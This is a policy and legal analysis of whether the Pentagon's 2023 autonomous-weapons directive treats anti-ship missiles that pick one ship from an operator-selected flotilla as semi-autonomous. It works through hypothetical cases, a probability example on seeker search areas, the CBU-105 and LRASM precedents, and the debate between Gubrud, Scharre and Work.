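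The same distinction applies at sea. On the better reading, a scattered ship is covered if something still ties it to the operator's list, such as a new position sent over a radio link or a feature that distinguishes it from its sister ships. It is not covered if the missile would have attacked any frigate of the right class. But the case as stated is undecided, because the definition gives no standard for how strong the tie must be and does not rule out the view that a scattered group is no longer a group.

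Commanders could reduce the problem without a new definition. The 2023 rule on staying within the intended time and area also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include the ships' spacing. For example, the crew might program the missile to break off unless it detects at least two warships within five miles of each other. This would waste some missiles, and an enemy who learned the rule would scatter its ships every time.

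### A warship nobody saw

In the next case, the three ships stay together, but a fourth warship that the operator never knew about joins them during the flight, and the missile hits it. In the missile's sensor data, this looks like a success, because there is a tight cluster of enemy warships and a hit on one of them.

The operator's selection does not cover the fourth ship. The 2023 glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or a group for engagement, and nobody has identified this ship, either by itself or as one of the three. Even if the commander welcomes the result, nobody selected the ship. On Sari's account of the law, there is also a gap in verification, because no person checked the fourth ship before the attack. An enemy destroyer is probably a lawful target anyway, but a hospital ship or a neutral frigate that joined the same cluster would not be.

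There is also a reasonable argument that the operator did select the fourth ship. If the flotilla is a unit, like the Joint Chiefs' brigade, the ship became part of it on arrival, and the operator had selected the flotilla. People who order attacks on groups often don't have an exact count. A distant radar may show two ships close together as one contact, and an officer who orders a strike on a tank formation may have seen only some of the tanks. If every uncounted member fell outside the selection, many ordinary attacks would no longer count as operator-selected.

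This argument is strongest for a ship that was in the formation all along, because it belonged to the specific group the operator picked, even though the operator miscounted. The argument is weaker for a ship that arrived later. If later arrivals count, an operator could select three ships, and the missile could attack any ship in the fleet of twelve that they had joined. The original three remain covered whether or not later arrivals count.

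### A merchant ship in the middle

The definition still covers the three warships if a neutral merchant ship is sailing among them. It refers to a group of "potential targets", and the merchant ship is not one, so it is not part of the group no matter how close it sails. If "discrete" required empty water around the group, any passing fishing boat could stop the warships from meeting the definition.

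A hit on the merchant ship would be an unintended engagement. A hit on a warship from the operator's list could also be one if the explosion sinks the merchant ship alongside, because the directive's definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

What the crew knows also matters. If the merchant ship entered the group unnoticed, the crew still intended to attack only warships. If they knew it was there and that the missile could not reliably tell it from a frigate, it is hard to believe they intended to engage only the warships. Senior reviewers must check that a weapon's selection logic accounts for risks to non-targets, but a missile that qualifies as semi-autonomous does not go through that review.

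### Any destroyer of one class inside a box

In this case the operator has no track, and the order is to hit any destroyer of one class inside a box on the chart. Those destroyers are not a specific target group, because a class of destroyer is a type of target, and the box may contain no such ships or six that have nothing to do with each other.

Adding a geographic area to a type of target does not seem enough to make a specific target group, even though "every destroyer of this class in this box at noon" is arguably a definite set whether or not anyone knows what is in it. The directive already expects every weapon it covers, including autonomous ones, to complete its attacks within a geographic area that matches the commander's intentions. If adding an area were enough, any autonomous weapon that looked for a type of target and obeyed this rule would count as semi-autonomous, and the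 exclusion of types would exclude almost nothing.

Sari draws a similar line, but for international law. In Sari's account, a homing missile sent after one chosen target does not select anything, because it has no alternatives to choose between. But if the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may take any member of a class within a search area, the missile "shades into" a different kind of system, which finds individual members of a category by itself. Sari's model for that kind is the Harpy, which attacks when a radar signal it detects matches one in its library of hostile signals.

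### The same box, with one known destroyer

In the final case, the crew gives the same order, but intelligence reports exactly one destroyer of that class in the box. The missile's route and software are unchanged. Has the operator now selected a ship?

The operator may have selected an *individual target*, which the directive also allows, and used the class and the box only to find it. Sari quotes a 2025 American paper to the United Nations that describes such missiles this way. According to the paper, the operator generally fires when they expect the weapon to find and lock on to the target they intend to strike. A crew with good intelligence about a lone destroyer has that expectation, unlike a crew searching a box it hasn't examined.

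A useful test is how the crew would react if the intelligence was wrong and the missile hit another destroyer of the same class. They had selected a ship if they would regard this as a mistake, and a type if they would regard it as a success. An order to hit "any" destroyer points to a type, while one to hit "the destroyer reported at this position" points to a ship. As with the flotilla, the wording of the order matters even though the missile behaves identically.

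The directive does not specify whether an operator can select a ship by a description that only one ship happens to fit. The age of the report of the ship's location also matters, because a second destroyer could enter the search area before the missile arrives, and the missile would then have to pick between two ships that fit the description.

| Case | Membership | Place | Description | Verdict on the 2023 text |
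|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile hits the largest of three ships tracked together | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The three ships scatter during the flight | Covered if something still ties the ship to the list | Covers only ships still in the area | Covers any ship that matches | Undecided |
| Missile hits a warship that joined unseen | Not covered, unless the flotilla counts as a unit | Covered | Covered if it matches | Not covered |
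| A merchant ship sails among the warships | Covers the warships only | Covers the merchant ship too | Covers the warships only | Warships covered, merchant ship not |
| Any destroyer of one class in a box | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Same order, with exactly one such destroyer reported | Covered if the operator means that ship | Covered | Covered | Undecided |

The place reading would count a merchant ship in the same area as part of an enemy flotilla, which is reason enough to reject it in its pure form. The place and description readings would also both cover the search of the box, although the definition excludes types. Only the membership reading gives that exclusion any effect, but it is also the hardest of the three for a missile to apply.

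### Proposals to tighten the definition

Tan wants the Pentagon to use the update ordered in June 2026 to expand the definition of a target group and deal with its edge cases, but does not propose wording. CSIS proposes rewording a different glossary entry to bring targeting software under the directive. It would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", munition or software, that can select and engage targets by itself. This would not change the definition of a target group or the verdict on any of the six cases.

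The closest attempt to write a rule about groups comes from government experts at the United Nations, who have been working on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Sari traces how the chair's drafts changed. Under the September 2025 draft, a system could count as autonomous even if a human operator set its targets. Some delegations worried that a later version of the clause would cover existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles. The March 2026 draft excluded attacks in which personnel choose "the specific target(s)", and by June the exclusion also covered a "group of targets to be engaged by the system".

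The UN's June draft resembles the Pentagon's rule in this respect, but it also stated that a system can be autonomous when a person has determined "a set of potential targets". Under the directive, a weapon can remain semi-autonomous when an operator selects a "discrete group of potential targets", so almost the same words lead to the opposite result. A missile that hits the largest of three warships could fall on either side of the UN draft, because a person determined the group but all three ships are potential targets until the missile picks the one it will engage. Sari explains the exclusion by arguing that a weapon sent after a single preselected target makes no choice between alternatives, which doesn't justify excluding a missile that chooses among three.

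The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's central sentence covers weapons and linked technology that are together "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. The sentence depends on what a weapon can do and does not mention groups. A missile that can search an area would fit it even when the crew fires at three tracked ships, so a treaty built on this sentence would need a separate exclusion to leave such attacks out. The report contains elements for a possible instrument and does not bind the Pentagon.

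The most useful addition to the directive would be a rule that a group consists only of the targets in it when the operator selects it. The department could also specify that a weapon may engage those targets only while it can distinguish them from other objects. These rules would exclude ships that arrive later and give a usable answer for scattered ships. But a missile that cannot tell one frigate from its sister ship might fail the second requirement whenever another frigate of that class could be nearby, and the Navy might have to send missiles it now treats as semi-autonomous to senior review. A looser rule could count any enemy warship found with the group, which would suit existing seekers better but would let the missile attack ships that no operator had selected. Until the department chooses, a service that is unsure about a weapon can ask the working group that the 2023 directive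 created to advise on whether senior approval is necessary.

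## Can procedures ensure that the seeker finds only the ships the operator chose?

An operator selects particular ships, but a seeker can only find ships by where they are and what they look like. The directive's glossary counts "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous if they "rely on TTPs to maximize the probability" (TTPs are tactics, techniques, and procedures) that the only targets in the acquisition basket when the seeker switches on are ones an operator selected. The 2023 version of this clause is the same as the 2012 version, except that "human operator" became "operator".

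Procedures cannot guarantee that the seeker finds only the ships the operator chose. Even with procedures in place, the chance of that ranges from very unlikely to very likely, depending mostly on how old the crew's information is when the seeker switches on and how many other ships are nearby.

### How procedure narrows what the seeker can find

The method predates guided missiles. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found an enemy ship before firing and aimed at it, so the torpedo was likely to detect the ship they had chosen.

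A modern pilot firing at aircraft beyond visual range does much the same. The missile may carry no data about a particular enemy aircraft. It flies to a set point, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters, and the pilot has to arrange the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in view at that moment. For an anti-ship missile, equivalent rules could set where the seeker switches on, the direction of approach, the maximum age of the ships' reported position, and the maximum amount of other traffic. Scharre has compared homing munitions to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", and CNAS (2023) adds that the Harpoon anti-ship missile works similarly. The missile can't be recalled, so other ships have to be out of the way before launch.

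The missile's design also helps limit the seeker to the ships the operator chose. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. It is useless unless the crew already know where a radar is. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours while searching. Its seeker need not be more capable than HARM's, but its operator can launch it without knowing of any particular radar. An anti-ship missile that flies for 24 minutes falls between the two, so its crew have to rely more on procedure than a HARM crew do.

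### "Maximize" without a minimum

The clause does not specify how high the probability has to be. Read literally, it lets a crew "maximize" the probability by doing everything their equipment allows, even if the chance of a clear basket is still only 1%. The 2023 definition of failure rules out the opposite reading, under which a crew would never fire because that is the surest way to keep the wrong ships out of the basket.

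Other parts of the 2023 directive don't set a number either. The standard for testing, training and procedures is only "sufficient confidence". The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, so the department evidently expected to need such thresholds. But the directive doesn't set them or connect them to the acquisition basket.

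The main definition's test of intended use implies that the procedures should at least give the crew good reason to expect that the missile will find the ships they chose.

Summaries of the definition can easily omit the condition about procedure. In an Air Force Research Laboratory slide presentation, *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, Gray (2023) paraphrased the definition as one that "includes lock-on-after launch homing munitions", without mentioning TTPs. Gray concluded that much of the laboratory's work on target recognition for munitions "falls under semi-autonomous weapons". That may well be correct, but locking on after launch does not by itself make a weapon semi-autonomous. A weapon that flew to an empty stretch of sea and locked on to the first frigate it met would also lock on after launch, though no operator had chosen that frigate.

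One badly planned attack does not change the missile's category, just as an accidental hit on the wrong ship does not. But combatant commanders must still follow the weapon's tactics, techniques and procedures, which the services have to review periodically. If the Navy wrote a missile's procedures for open ocean, a commander who fired it into a crowded strait would breach the policy.

### A worked example

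The figures below are hypothetical. As before, the missile takes 24 minutes to fly 200 nautical miles at 500 knots. The ship the operator selected can do 30 knots, slightly more than the ships in the earlier examples, so when the missile arrives the ship may be up to 12 nautical miles from its position at launch. It could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π × 12², or about 452 square nautical miles.

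Suppose that the crew knew the ship's exact position at launch and that the seeker's basket covers the whole circle and nothing more. Suppose also that other vessels are scattered independently and at random. The number of them in the circle then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events. If *d* is the average number of other vessels per square mile and *A* is the area, the expected number is *d* × *A*, and

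chance that no other vessel is in the basket = e^(−*dA*)

The two densities, one other vessel per 100 square miles and one per 1,000, are assumptions chosen to show the range, not measurements of shipping.

Recognition software adds one more term. If it wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of other vessels, and judges each one independently, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − e^(−*fdA*)

The last column of the table sets *f* at 2%, which is also an assumption. The update in the second and fourth rows is a fresh, exact position that reaches the missile two minutes before the seeker switches on. A ship at 30 knots can move only one nautical mile in that time.

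| Case | Area (square nautical miles) | Other vessels expected | Chance of none | Chance of a false match at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vessel per 100 square miles, no update | 452 | 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| One vessel per 100 square miles, with update | 3 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.06% |
| One vessel per 1,000 square miles, no update | 452 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.9% |
| One vessel per 1,000 square miles, with update | 3 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.006% |

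The update makes so much difference because the area grows with the square of the information's age. Cutting that age from 24 minutes to two divides the radius by 12 and the area by 144. In the busier sea, the basket almost certainly contains another vessel at 24 minutes and almost certainly contains none at two. Even in the emptier sea, the chance that the basket contains another vessel is more than one in three without an update.

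### Late, stale and missing updates

An engineering paper on ground targets supports the general point. In *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (2005), Britton, Manchanda and Salmond of the British defence company QinetiQ found that a seeker could not cover all the movement a target might make in a flight of several minutes, so the missile would need a data link to receive an update on the target's position. They called the timing of this update critical. If it comes too early, the target can leave the search area again before the missile arrives, and if it comes too late, the missile has already flown past. In their worked example, the missile has about 17 nautical miles left to fly when the update arrives, which gives it some room to turn.

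The example also assumes an instantaneous update, but Britton and colleagues point out that someone has to collect and process the image or radar track before sending it. If that takes three minutes, the position is five minutes old when the seeker switches on. The ship could then be anywhere in an area of about 20 square miles, and the chance of a clear basket in the busier sea falls from 97% to 82%.

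Updates can also fail to arrive. In 1993 the Canadian navy asked the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to help find out why messages from its ships were not reaching Standard Missile 2, an air-defence missile, in flight. According to *Captive Seeker with Real-Time Analysis Capability*, those messages update the target information so that the missile can acquire its target at the end of its flight. If one update in ten went missing in the example, the average chance of a clear basket in the busier sea would drop from 97% to about 87%, and nearly all of the shortfall would come from the shots that got no update. A crew could avoid most of that risk by programming the missile to break off if it receives no update, though this would waste some missiles.

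An enemy has good reason to jam the link. Horowitz told Schneider in March 2026 (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*) that jamming had led Ukraine to field some weapons that can finish the last kilometre on their own, sometimes with an onboard library of permitted targets. A navy that expected to lose its links would be tempted to replace them with onboard guidance too, but over a much larger area.

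Without an update, the crew could instead narrow the basket. If the seeker examines only 100 of the 452 square miles, the chance that no other vessel is there rises from 1% to 37% in the busier sea. But if the selected ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the missile has only a 22% chance of finding it. The clause concerns keeping other targets out of the basket and does not expressly require the selected ship to be in it. Crews still want to hit a target, however, which pushes them towards a wider search.

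The assumption that ships are randomly scattered is probably the least realistic one. Merchant ships follow lanes and fishing boats gather in fleets, so an average density for a whole sea can be badly wrong for a particular circle. The directive also requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and an adversary can easily hide by sailing among merchant ships.

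### What better recognition adds

In the example, the recognition software has a 91% chance of rejecting every other vessel in the basket, even in the busier sea without an update, where the basket almost certainly contains some. To match the 97% that the update achieves on its own, the software would have to wrongly accept no more than about 0.7% of other vessels. Even when it does wrongly accept one, the missile may still hit the selected ship, because that ship may also be in view and score higher.

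However, the 9% chance of a false match without an update depends on the 2% error rate. If the error rate at sea turned out to be 10%, that chance would be 36%. Gray warns in the slides that recognition software trained on simulated images performs worse on real sensor data, and calls this mismatch a significant problem for the department. The software in a munition also has to run on cheap sensors and limited processors and reach an answer in seconds to minutes. Gray thinks that several munitions sharing what they detect would probably identify targets with more confidence, though sharing would help less if the same decoy or bad weather fooled all of them.

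A designer also cannot eliminate error by requiring a perfect match. Gubrud (2015), who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a missile that required complete certainty would never hit anything. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but makes the missile reject the right ship more often.

An average error rate also doesn't show which ships the software gets wrong. The software may reject nearly every trawler and tanker but still accept nearly every frigate of the target class, including a neutral navy's frigate or an enemy frigate that the operator never selected. It can accept that enemy frigate without malfunctioning.

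### Can recognition stand in for procedure?

Recognition software can arguably help satisfy the clause, which refers to the only *targets* within the basket. One could define a target as something the seeker would accept, so a tanker that the software reliably rejects would not count. On that reading, recognition directly raises the probability that the only targets in the basket are ones the operator selected, from 1% to 91% in the busier sea without any update.

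But the munition still has to "rely on TTPs", and software is not a tactic, technique or procedure. A supporter could reply that choosing which ship descriptions to load and where to set the threshold is a procedure. That is reasonable when the crew make those choices for a particular attack, knowing the software's error rate and what traffic to expect. If the manufacturer fixed the descriptions and threshold years earlier, the crew are relying on the munition's design, not on procedure.

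A missile that falls outside the clause could still be semi-autonomous, because the clause is only one of the examples in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. It could qualify under the separate clause on automated functions. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a missile remains semi-autonomous if it uses automatic recognition to make sure that it hits only the targets a person has chosen. They wrote as outside analysts, so their view is not Pentagon policy.

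Their argument works only if the software can tell the chosen ships from others like them. In a presentation of their work, Britton and colleagues predicted that rules of engagement would shift from requiring a seeker to hit "a valid target" to requiring it to hit "the nominated target". A seeker that recognises destroyers of a certain class can identify valid targets, with some error, but two destroyers of that class may be equally valid when the operator has nominated only one. The directive's test is whether an operator selected the ship, which is closer to nomination than to validity.

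Britton and colleagues also proposed a way for the seeker to recognize the target the operator chose. The targeting network sends the missile a map of the chosen target and the objects around it, including any it must avoid, with an estimate of each object's position and size. When the missile arrives, its seeker maps the whole area and works out which object is most probably the chosen one. It also calculates a confidence level for the match, and commanders can set the level required before the missile attacks. At sea, such a missile might pick out one destroyer by its place in a formation, even with a sister ship nearby. The method makes better use of fresh information, but it relies heavily on position, so it still needs a late update when targets are moving.

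The American record suggests that officials have not trusted recognition alone over a wide area. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s and never saw combat, closely resembles the worked example without an update. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the crew fired it at an enemy ship on an estimated bearing and range. If the missile found nothing at the end of its run, it used radar to search the area the ship could have reached at maximum speed since launch. Work classes it as an autonomous "bounded search" weapon.

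That classification is not official, and the Navy had retired the missile long before the directive existed. One could also argue that the crew had selected a ship and the missile searched only to find it again, though after a long flight without an update, there might be little assurance that it found the same ship.

Work's other example had more discriminating software. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small American cruise missile designed to find mobile missile launchers, would attack only objects that matched its library of approved targets. It could search a box of 62 square miles, less than a seventh of the area of the circle in the worked example. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A data link could have solved the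 problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something else to attack. The comparison is not exact, because land is more cluttered than open sea, but Pentagon leaders did not think recognition software and a bounded search area were enough to justify fielding this weapon.

Horowitz draws a similar contrast in the Schneider interview. In the first case, a pilot who believes an enemy radar is present launches a fire-and-forget missile at it, and nobody controls the missile after that. Horowitz calls this weapon semi-autonomous, and admits that the radar could be on top of a school. The newer kind of weapon flies to an area and checks one image after another until it finds a target such as a Russian tank. Its classifier might well make fewer mistakes than the older missile's seeker, but the person who launches it doesn't need to have a particular tank in mind.

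Gubrud rejects the distinction. In Gubrud's view, a missile that acquires its target after launch is operating without further human intervention, so it is autonomous whether or not the crew planned the shot carefully. If it hits the intended ship, it simply "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". This reasonably describes what the missile does and fits the capability-based half of the directive's definitions, but it leaves out the part of the directive that depends on intended use. It would also put the Wren torpedo in the same category as a missile that searches for any frigate within range. Gubrud accepts that many existing weapons would count as autonomous and suggests that a treaty could exempt some of them by name.

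Under the directive as written, recognition software can support procedures but is a poor substitute for them. A crew can send the missile a fresh position, use the software to reject a stray trawler, and stay well within the clause. But if the crew sends the same missile to search 452 square miles for a class of destroyer, it is relying on the software to choose which ship to attack, however good the software is. The hardest case is a missile that can recognise an individual ship by a unique feature, which Scharre and Horowitz thought might become possible as the technology improved. Such a missile could search a wide area and still attack only ships that a person had picked. That would satisfy the main definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the missile would hardly rely on TTPs to ensure that only those ships were in the seeker's basket. The Navy would have to show that the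 feature was unique and that the seeker could detect it at sea, in bad weather and when an enemy was trying to hide it.

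## How have weapons that choose within a group been classified, and who disagrees?

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a ruling on a missile that picks one ship from a flotilla an operator chose. The closest precedent is from land warfare, where American forces have dropped weapons on groups of armoured vehicles and let each submunition find its own vehicle. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, classes those weapons as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon reportedly also classes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), the main case in the public argument, as semi-autonomous. But most of the public evidence on LRASM shows it looking for one ship that people had already chosen, so it is a weaker precedent for the flotilla case than it first seems.

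### Submunitions that share out a group

Work describes "two-stage" munitions, which attack a concentrated group of targets that a person has selected. A guided carrier flies to the group and releases smaller weapons over it, each of which selects and attacks one target with no further human action. The Army designed one version of its ATACMS missile to carry six such submunitions up to 190 miles, but never fielded it. American forces did field the CBU-105, and used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This air-dropped weapon scatters 40 "skeets" over an area about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle.

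Work does not deny that a skeet selects its target, and writes that American forces have for decades trusted weapons to pick and attack targets as their "proxy" in the last stage of an attack. In Work's view, this does not make a weapon autonomous, because a person has already chosen to attack the group, which is the choice that matters under the directive. Some readers think such weapons violate the policy because no operator selected the individual targets. Work replies in a note that the directive expressly lets operators select "specific target groups", so once a person approves an attack on a group, the weapon may autonomously destroy any target in it and still count as semi-autonomous.

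Work also offers a rule of thumb based on timing. A person chooses the target or group before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. The missile sent against four warships fits both descriptions, because a person chooses the group before launch and the missile selects a ship afterward. The rule therefore doesn't settle this case, and Work's conclusion depends on the directive's reference to groups.

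There is also a practical argument against requiring a person to approve each attack. The skeets strike within seconds of their release, so one bomb would need 40 operators.

Work's reading carries some weight because Work held the Pentagon's second-highest post for three years while the 2012 text was in force. But the paper dates from 2021, after Work left office, and is not a Pentagon ruling. Scharre and Horowitz commented on a draft, so their similar views are not fully independent support. Work also quotes the 2012 rule against engaging targets that no operator had selected as if it covered every semi-autonomous weapon, but it applied only to weapons aboard uncrewed platforms that had lost communications, and the Pentagon dropped it in 2023. The directive still contains the other passage Work relies on, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the flotilla example now strengthens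 Work's reading of it.

The precedent fits a bomb better than a long-range missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares the CBU-105 to a salvo of forty homing munitions fired at tightly packed targets. Each of its skeets can search for only a few seconds, so the crew must know that a group of tanks is at a particular place and time. If a missile flies for 24 minutes, the ships in the targeted group can scatter and other ships can arrive before it gets there.

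The choice also matters more when there is only one weapon. A crew that drops 40 skeets on a column of tanks wants to destroy the column and has little reason to care which skeet hits which tank. A single missile hits one ship and leaves the other three, so its software determines which crew is attacked. Work's argument covers this case too, because it requires only that a person approved an attack on the group. But Work did not have to defend it in a case where the choice had such consequences.

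### What officials and the manufacturer have called LRASM

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early military research, started the LRASM programme with the Navy and the Air Force in 2009 to develop a successor to the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a range of 67 nautical miles. Lockheed Martin builds LRASM, which can fly up to 500 nautical miles, according to *Army of None*. The missile has a data link, an infrared seeker, and sensors that detect ships' radio and radar signals.

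Official descriptions of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) have changed over time. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) described the goal as an "autonomous, precision-guided" missile, but DARPA's later programme page, *LRASM*, uses "semi-autonomous". *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the Navy's air-launched weapons, also refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that let the missile find specific targets from less precise information.

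Lockheed also changed how its website described the missile. The description once used "autonomous" three times. After The New York Times wrote about LRASM in November 2014, Lockheed replaced the word with "semiautonomous" in several places, and later removed both words. Scharre, who traced these edits, presumes the missile worked the same way throughout.

None of these descriptions is a formal classification. An engineer may call a missile autonomous simply because it steers itself, so DARPA's early wording wasn't an admission that LRASM was an autonomous weapon under the directive. The later wording is also weak evidence of how the directive would classify LRASM, because NAVAIR applies "semi-autonomous" to the guidance software, whereas the directive classifies whole weapon systems.

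Lockheed's programme manager, Dick Tate, gave a different account. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he described the missile's electronics as permitting "man-in-the-loop" guidance in the final phase. If a person confirmed the ship at that point, there would be little dispute that an operator had selected it. But DARPA's account of the first flight says the missile found the ship by itself, and Lockheed's later publicity shows it attacking without communications. Tate may have been describing an option for crews with a working link.

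The most direct evidence of LRASM's official classification is second-hand. Gubrud asked officials at a DARPA event in December 2013 whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon system, and they did not answer. New York Times reporter John Markoff later got confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

The reasoning behind that classification does not appear to be public. The Pentagon could have treated LRASM's targets as individual ships, treated them as specific target groups, or relied on the clause about fire-and-forget missiles. LRASM would be a precedent for weapons that choose within a group only if the Pentagon treated its targets as specific target groups. The 2023 directive calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt from senior review, but does not require anyone to publish it.

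According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Since the Navy openly advertises LRASM, their silence suggests that they still don't regard it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

### The test with three ships

In November 2014 The New York Times reported that an LRASM prototype had chosen among three ships during a test the year before. A fuller account of the test suggests that it was not an example of a weapon choosing within a group.

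Defense Media Network's *LRASM* describes a test on 27 August 2013, in which a B-1B bomber released the prototype off southern California towards three moving target vessels, each 260 feet long. The testers had stacked cargo containers on the vessels to make them look like escort ships, and had added transmitters that imitated enemy radars and radios. The missile followed a programmed course for the first half of the flight. It then detected all three vessels from their transmissions, identified the one it was supposed to hit, locked on with its infrared seeker and struck within several feet of the planned point.

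Artie Mabbett, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the missile detected all the targets and engaged only the one "we had told it to". The testers had therefore chosen the ship. The other two vessels tested whether the missile could tell them apart from its target, and hitting either would presumably have been a failure. If the test had been of a choice within the group, any of the three would have been an acceptable target.

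StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2013) describes something closer to an open search. In its account, the bomber sent the missile toward three ships, and the missile flew a search pattern, looking for signs of any of them, until it found one. Mabbett, who ran the programme, is the better source. DARPA's announcement doesn't settle which account is right, because it mentions only one target ship. It confirms that the missile switched to autonomous guidance about halfway and detected the ship by itself.

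Even in Mabbett's version, it is unclear how the testers specified which ship the missile should hit. They may have loaded a description, such as the pattern of signals from one vessel's transmitter, which can single out one ship among three on a closed range but might fit several at sea. The test shows that the missile could match a target to stored data, but not that it could find a particular destroyer when a sister ship was nearby. Mabbett also said the missile could engage targets without much prior knowledge, which is useful for a crew with poor information but leaves more of the identification to the missile.

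A second prototype hit another moving target ship on 12 November 2013. According to DARPA (2013), both missiles used their onboard sensors to detect, engage and hit the ships. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an LRASM test in which the B-1B sent the missile target updates in flight. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found and verified the ship, and hit it. Such updates make the missile more likely to find the intended ship, but its software still has to recognise the ship.

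### One video, two readings

Gubrud and Scharre both discuss a Lockheed video that simulates an LRASM attack. They agree on most of what it shows but disagree about which part matters.

In the video, which *Army of None* describes in detail, a satellite finds a group of enemy warships and sends their location to an American destroyer. A sailor looks at the ships on a screen and launches two missiles at the group's cruiser. A fighter aircraft fires a third missile at a destroyer in the same group. The missiles receive data by radio and satellite until they enter an area where communications and satellite navigation do not work. They then steer around two unexpected threats.

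The video then shows five objects, each with an identification number, that one missile's sensors have detected. The target has moved since launch, so at first it could be any of the five. The missile narrows the target's possible location until only three objects remain, then scans them and settles on number 24. The words "criteria match" appear in a caption. The missile drops close to the water and scans the ships once more to confirm its target before attacking.

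Scharre treats the launch as decisive, when the captions name a cruiser and a destroyer as the targets. In his account, people have already tracked those ships and decided to attack them, and the missile uses its sensors only to identify the ship it was sent to destroy. Gubrud focuses on the end of the flight, when the missile, out of contact with any person, searches for a fleet and identifies the one ship it will attack.

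Scharre's reading of the video is stronger under the directive. The operators selected individual ships, so the attack qualifies as semi-autonomous without relying on target groups. But the video is a manufacturer's simulation that shows only one way to use the weapon, and, as Scharre acknowledges, it does not explain how the missile narrows the area.

Lockheed's written description is more ambiguous. The company has said that LRASM can find and destroy its "predefined target". Scharre points out that the missile is semi-autonomous if this means a ship that a person chose, but autonomous if it means a general class, such as enemy ships, that the missile may hunt over a wide area. Defense Media Network wrote that operators could fire LRASM into a crowded area of ocean and hit "specific types of enemy shipping", perhaps even particular ships. If the Navy intended crews to use it against a type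 of ship rather than a particular ship, the 2023 text would require senior review. There does not appear to be public information on whether the missile's planning software accepts such an order.

Scharre's defence of LRASM also does not fully apply to the flotilla missile. He says that LRASM can identify objects but "doesn't have the freedom to choose its own targets". A missile that may hit any of four ships has some of that freedom, though a person has limited it to those four. A defender of that missile would have to rely on the directive's group clause and the precedent of the skeets.

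### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud accepts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, calling it "quite helpful" because it avoids arguments about free will, but objects to the semi-autonomous category. A weapon in that category may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, including seeking, identifying and prioritising targets. A person need only select the targets, and can do so before the weapon starts looking. The Pentagon can therefore send a weapon "on a hunting mission" and still call it semi-autonomous.

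The 2012 directive did not explain what selecting a target involves. Gubrud asked whether it means a commander's decision, an operator's commands to the weapon, or a person's approval of something the weapon has found. Gubrud also asked whether the person could specify a target by its location, its behaviour or just its type, and how a weapon chooses when it finds a group but can attack only some of it. Gubrud worried that the Pentagon's answers would become more permissive as the technology improved.

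The Pentagon later took the opposite position on one of these questions by excluding types of target from its 2023 definition of a target group. Gubrud also asked how a weapon should choose among a group's members, which the definition does not explain.

Gubrud also argues that the missile makes a real decision even when a person has chosen one ship. The operator has a particular cruiser in mind, but the missile has only radar echoes and infrared images. These signals change with the angle and the weather, and an enemy may be manipulating them. The missile's software has to decide whether they come from the cruiser. Gubrud compares this to Plato's cave, where prisoners mistake shadows on a wall for the things that cast them, because at the end of its flight the missile has to aim at what its sensors detect, and the ship the operator selected is only an idea.

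This argument applies to every homing missile that acquires its target after launch, whether the operator chose a ship or a flotilla. A missile with four acceptable targets has to make the same judgment about whether each object belongs to the group, and then choose which one to hit. Someone persuaded by Gubrud would therefore find the flotilla missile worse than the LRASM in the video, but would not call either semi-autonomous in any useful sense.

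Gubrud concludes that using such weapons delegates fatal decisions to machines, and quotes the scholar Heather Roff, who called the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "a distinction without a difference". Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* describes Roff's Arizona State University study, which catalogues autonomy in existing weapons and counts homing as one form. The study supports Gubrud's description of how missiles work, but the Pentagon's categories could still be useful, because two weapons that both home in on targets can differ in how much their operators knew at launch.

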